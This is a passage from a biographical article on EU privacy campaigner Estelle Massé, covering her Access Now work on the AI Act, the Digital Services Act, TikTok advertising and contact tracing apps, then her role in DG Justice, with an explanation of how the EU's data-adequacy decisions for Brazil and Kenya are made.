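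The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and kept the risk-based design, but the campaigners got some of what they wanted. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, and people can complain to a regulator or ask for an explanation of some decisions. The Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, but it lets the police use live facial recognition in public for some purposes, and migration authorities have looser transparency duties. The bans have applied since February 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, and as of late 2026 the Act is in force but does not yet apply in full.

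### Advertising, contact tracing and network fees

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content, advertising and other risks. Access Now lists three sets of proposed amendments under Massé's name between May and July 2021, two of them for parliamentary committees. The Ukraine letter mentions one of Access Now's aims, a ban on microtargeted advertising. The final law contains a narrower ban. It prohibits showing children ads based on profiling, and showing adults such ads when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion.

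Access Now also confronted TikTok over this practice. According to Access Now, on 5 July 2022 it told the company to drop a plan to impose personalised ads on all users over 18, and called on the European Data Protection Board to intervene. TikTok had planned to stop asking for consent and rely instead on legitimate interest, the legal ground that Access Now had tried to narrow in the GDPR negotiations. A week later TikTok paused the plan in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Access Now linked the pause to its own demand, but Italy's data protection authority, which could impose fines, had also warned TikTok that month. In February 2023 Access Now questioned the company about "Focused View", a new advertising feature. In April it published a guide to switching off TikTok's targeted ads, which the company still ran in Europe but users there could refuse.

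*One year under COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, from October 2021, is one of the few joint works from these years that name Massé as an author. She wrote it with Reich and Simon for Access Now and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), drawing on research in twelve EU countries. The apps were meant to warn people who had been near someone with the virus. Campaigners had feared that governments would use them for mass surveillance, and Massé, Reich and Simon acknowledged that this had not happened. They gave some of the credit to the privacy experts who worked on the apps' design, and some to Google and Apple, whose software most of the apps used. But nobody outside the two companies could fully check their privacy promises, and governments had little choice but to accept those promises.

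The report mainly criticized governments for launching the apps in a hurry, without a public debate or good evidence that they worked. In Czechia, Poland, Hungary, Slovenia and Spain, the data protection checks that the GDPR requires before launch were missing, limited or late. By early 2021, 49% of people in Ireland and 45% in Finland had downloaded their national app, compared with under 20% in most EU countries. Massé and colleagues noted that the countries with high download rates had published their source code and held public debates, and concluded that openness builds trust. That is plausible, but people in those countries may already have trusted their governments more.

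Access Now and Liberties had also asked the Commission how the system that linked the national apps handled personal data. The Commission took five months to reply and referred them to a website. When they raised the missing checks, it answered that national data protection authorities were responsible for enforcement.

The last of these files concerned net neutrality, the subject of Massé's first campaign. In 2023 the Commission consulted on the telecoms companies' demand that large platforms pay a "fair share" of network costs. Campaigners saw such fees as a threat to the 2015 net neutrality rules. On 17 May Access Now wrote to Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, in a letter it lists under Massé's name. The Commission published the results of the consultation that October without proposing a fee.

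## Policy officer at the European Commission, after July 2023

Massé moved to the European Commission some time between July 2023 and May 2024. Access Now credits her with work in May and June 2023, and the last item it lists under her name is its 4 July 2023 criticism of the Commission's GDPR enforcement draft. This is consistent with her leaving that summer, though she may have started at the Commission later. On 22 May 2024 she sat on a panel at Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), an annual conference in Brussels. The organiser's notice, the Council of Europe's *CPDP 2024* (2024), puts "DG Justice" after her name.

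Two other sources do not narrow this down. The speaker profile *Estelle Massé* from the Privacy Symposium, a yearly conference in Venice, shows the Commission title beside sessions from April 2023, a month before Access Now published Massé's five-year GDPR report. Another copy of the profile shows the same title beside sessions from April 2022, so the organisers must have updated it afterwards. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2023) on a data protection committee that met that November lists only one Commission delegate, Alisa Vekeman from the unit Massé joined, so Massé's absence means little.

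The CPDP biography *Estelle Massé*, for the 2024 panel, describes the post most fully: Massé is a policy officer in the International Affairs and Data Flows unit of DG Justice, working on data protection and data flows worldwide "with a particular focus on Latin America and Africa". A newer CPDP profile, online in March 2026, gives the same post but omits the regions. Policy officers prepare files and represent their unit at meetings, while commissioners take the decisions.

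### What the unit does

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and the unit works on the legal routes for those transfers. The conference biography *Ms Alisa Vekeman* lists examples of this kind of work. Vekeman co-led the adequacy talks with South Korea and the modernisation of the standard contractual clauses, and she co-leads work on data flows with the United States.

Standard contractual clauses are ready-made terms that the Commission has approved. A company in Lyon that uses a payroll firm in Nairobi can put them in the contract, which requires the payroll firm to protect the data whatever Kenyan law requires. But the company needs such a contract with every partner and must also check that the other country's surveillance laws don't undermine its protections. An adequacy decision for a country removes the need for these clauses and checks when sending data there.

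The work is fairly close to Access Now's advice to foreign lawmakers, but an NGO could only make recommendations. The Commission can offer countries with strong privacy laws easier access to European data through an adequacy decision, so governments that want one have a reason to listen.

### How an adequacy decision is made: Brazil

The legal test is whether the other country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. People need comparable rights and a regulator able to enforce them, but the country's law does not have to copy the GDPR. The Commission also looks at when police and intelligence agencies can access the data, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield on that issue.

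The Commission first studies a country's law and discusses it with the government and the regulator. Brazil had passed a data protection law, the LGPD, and then set up an independent authority, the ANPD. By late 2024 the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, was discussing progress with the head of the ANPD.

The Commission then publishes a draft decision. It released its draft on Brazil on 5 September 2025, and the ANPD's *European Union releases preliminary version of adequacy decision* (2025) called this the start of the final phase.

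The draft then goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which has standard criteria for this, last revised in February 2018, and separate recommendations from 2020 on surveillance. The EDPB (2025) applied both in its opinion on Brazil. It welcomed the LGPD and the presidential decrees and binding ANPD rules that fill in the detail.

The Board adopted the opinion on 4 November. Its press release, the EDPB's *Draft adequacy decision for Brazil* (2025), praised the close alignment with EU law but listed points for the Commission to clarify or monitor. These included impact assessments, the checks an organisation makes before it uses data in a risky way, and how far Brazilian companies can invoke trade secrets to avoid telling people what they do with their data. The Board also asked about onward transfers, in which a Brazilian company passes European data to a third country.

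The harder questions were about how the LGPD applies to the state. The law generally does not cover public authorities that process data purely for public safety, national defence, state security or criminal investigations, but Brazil's Supreme Court has held that it partly applies to criminal investigations. The Board wanted the Commission to clarify how far the law applies there, what the ANPD can do about a police force that breaks it, and what Brazil means by "national security". The Commission must ask for the Board's opinion but does not have to follow it.

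After that, representatives of the EU countries have to approve the decision. The European Parliament has no vote at this stage. The Commission then adopts the decision, as it did for Brazil on 26 January 2026. Brazil adopted a matching decision on the EU the next day, according to *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026). The formal stages took less than five months.

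Businesses, public bodies and researchers can now send personal data between the EU and Brazil without additional safeguards. The two sides said this had created the world's largest area of free and safe data flows, with about 670 million consumers. The EU's decision excludes transfers made only for public security or law enforcement, which are covered by a separate agreement on cooperation with Europol. The exclusion only partly addresses the Board's concerns, because Brazilian police may still ask a company for data it has already received from Europe.

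The Commission and Brazil will each monitor changes in the other's law and carry out a first review of their adequacy decisions within four years. Either can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if the other's data protection weakens. The Court of Justice can also annul the EU's decision if someone challenges it.

Brazil ran its own procedure alongside the Commission's. Miola (2026), a director of the ANPD, describes the steps in a written vote, *Voto nº 1/2026/DIR-IM/CD*. The authority formally opened its assessment of the EU on 15 October 2024, and a year later its international department recommended recognition. The legal office then cleared the text, subject to some changes. Miola found the two systems easy to compare because the GDPR had strongly influenced the LGPD. Miola also acknowledges that Brazil still has only proposals for an equivalent of the EU's directive on police use of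 data, the same gap that concerned the Board.

Miola also expected economic benefits, citing research in which an adequacy decision raised a country's digital trade with the EU by 7 to 9% on average, relative to non-digital sectors. Brazil may not see the same gain, because that figure is an average for other countries and governments may be keener to seek adequacy when their digital trade is already growing.

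No available source links Massé to the Brazilian decision. Latin America was one of her two regions in 2024, so she may well have worked on it, but nothing shows in what capacity.

### The talks with Kenya

Kenya is at a much earlier stage. In *Opening remarks by European Union Deputy Ambassador Ondrej Šimek*, Šimek announced an adequacy dialogue with Kenya, the first in Africa, at a conference of African data protection authorities in Nairobi. Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya and European Union launched first Adequacy Dialogue on the African continent* dates the announcement to 7 May 2024 and links it to the trade agreement that the EU and Kenya had recently concluded.

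The Kenyan regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), has mostly presented adequacy as an economic opportunity. In ODPC's *Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision* (2024), the data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, predicted immense economic benefits. Kassait gave more detail that autumn in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*. The two sides were looking for gaps in Kenya's rules, but Kassait did not expect many because Kenya's 2019 law largely mirrors the GDPR. Like Brazil, Kenya would recognise the EU in return. Kassait hoped for a decision in 2025, perhaps by the middle of the year, and thought outsourcing firms in particular would gain.

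That date passed without a decision. On 20 November 2025 a senior Commission official said that Kenya might soon become the first African country with adequacy status (Newman, 2025, *Kenya nears EU data protection 'adequacy' decision, official says*). Two months later the Kenyan regulator was still making the economic case for adequacy in *Data Without Borders* (ODPC, 2026), which the German development ministry funded and the EU co-financed. No draft decision is known, so the talks seem not to have reached the stage that Brazil reached in September 2025.

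No source names Massé in connection with these talks either. Newman does not identify the "senior official", but that would be an odd description of a policy officer, so it was probably someone else.

### Public appearances

The CPDP panel of May 2024 was about model contractual clauses from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108, is open to countries outside Europe, and the model clauses serve much the same purpose as the Commission's standard ones. In November 2023 the treaty's committee adopted the second module of the clauses, which covers transfers from an organisation that decides how to use the data to a processor that only handles it on that organisation's behalf. The committee also ordered a third module for transfers between two processors.

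Massé's fellow panellists included the data protection authority of Mauritius, a speaker from Uruguay, Apple and the mobile industry association GSMA. They discussed whether the clauses were meant only for countries that had joined the treaty and what role the clauses could play worldwide. According to the Council of Europe, the panel agreed that the clauses could be useful in different regions, could act as a bridge, and should be widely used. The notice does not include individual speakers' remarks.

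The Privacy Symposium's profile, *Estelle Massé*, lists two sessions in Venice in May 2025. The first, on 12 May, was about how data protection law and AI affect each other, and the programme also listed speakers from Google and EDRi. The second, on 13 May, was about data transfers, with speakers listed from EDRi and the British data protection authority. Massé would have represented the Commission alongside former allies. However, the listed speakers may not all have attended, and neither session has a known transcript.

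The symposium also held a panel on Convention 108+, the modernised version of the treaty, on 13 May. The session page, *Convention 108+* (2025), lists no speakers. Massé's profile page, *Estelle Massé*, did not include the panel before the event and still had the same number of sessions in June, so there is no good reason to count the panel among her appearances.

The best evidence of Massé's work is the Council of Europe's *Draft Abridged Report* (2025), which lists her as the Commission's only representative at a meeting of the Convention 108 committee in Strasbourg from 17 to 19 June. By then, 33 of the 46 countries that had signed the modernised treaty had ratified it. The committee discussed whether countries needed more tools for sending data abroad, and it congratulated the Swiss authority on approving the model clauses for use in Switzerland. It also endorsed an expert report on data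 protection in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and decided to write guidelines on the subject.

Some of the committee's business concerned Massé's two regions. It gave observer status to the network of African data protection authorities, Ecuador, Colombia's regulator and a Chilean association of data protection professionals. The report lists the committee's decisions but not who argued for what, so Massé's contribution is unknown.

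An undated CPDP programme page also lists Massé as a speaker on the panel *International Data Transfers and Stakeholders on the Ground*. The panel was meant to move beyond legal technicalities and discuss what transfers mean for ordinary people and companies, including whether they have any real choice about their data leaving the EU. Hielke Hijmans of the Belgian data protection authority moderated, and the other speakers came from Salesforce, Ghent University and a transatlantic alliance of consumer groups. The page uses the newer of Massé's two CPDP biographies, so the panel was probably in 2025 or 2026. No appearance with a firm 2026 date is known.

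### Speaking for the institution

The Venice programme listed the speakers on its two 2025 panels by organisation, including "DG Justice", so audiences could reasonably take what Massé said there as the Commission's position. EU staff keep their freedom of expression, but they owe the institution loyalty and must notify it before publishing anything about the EU's work.

This makes Massé's own views harder to determine after 2023. On 4 July 2023 she criticised a legislative proposal from the Commission, and by May 2024 she worked for its department responsible for data protection policy. The proposal was about enforcement inside the EU, while her unit deals with countries outside it, so she may never have had to defend the text. She may still think her criticism was right, or she may have changed her mind after seeing how the Commission works.

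Data transfers to the United States are a more awkward case because they are part of the unit's work. The Commission approved the current arrangement over Access Now's objections. If Massé defended it on a panel now, she would be doing her job, so it would be poor evidence that she had changed her mind. Silence would be no better evidence that she still objects. No known article or interview since the move gives her personal view on either question.
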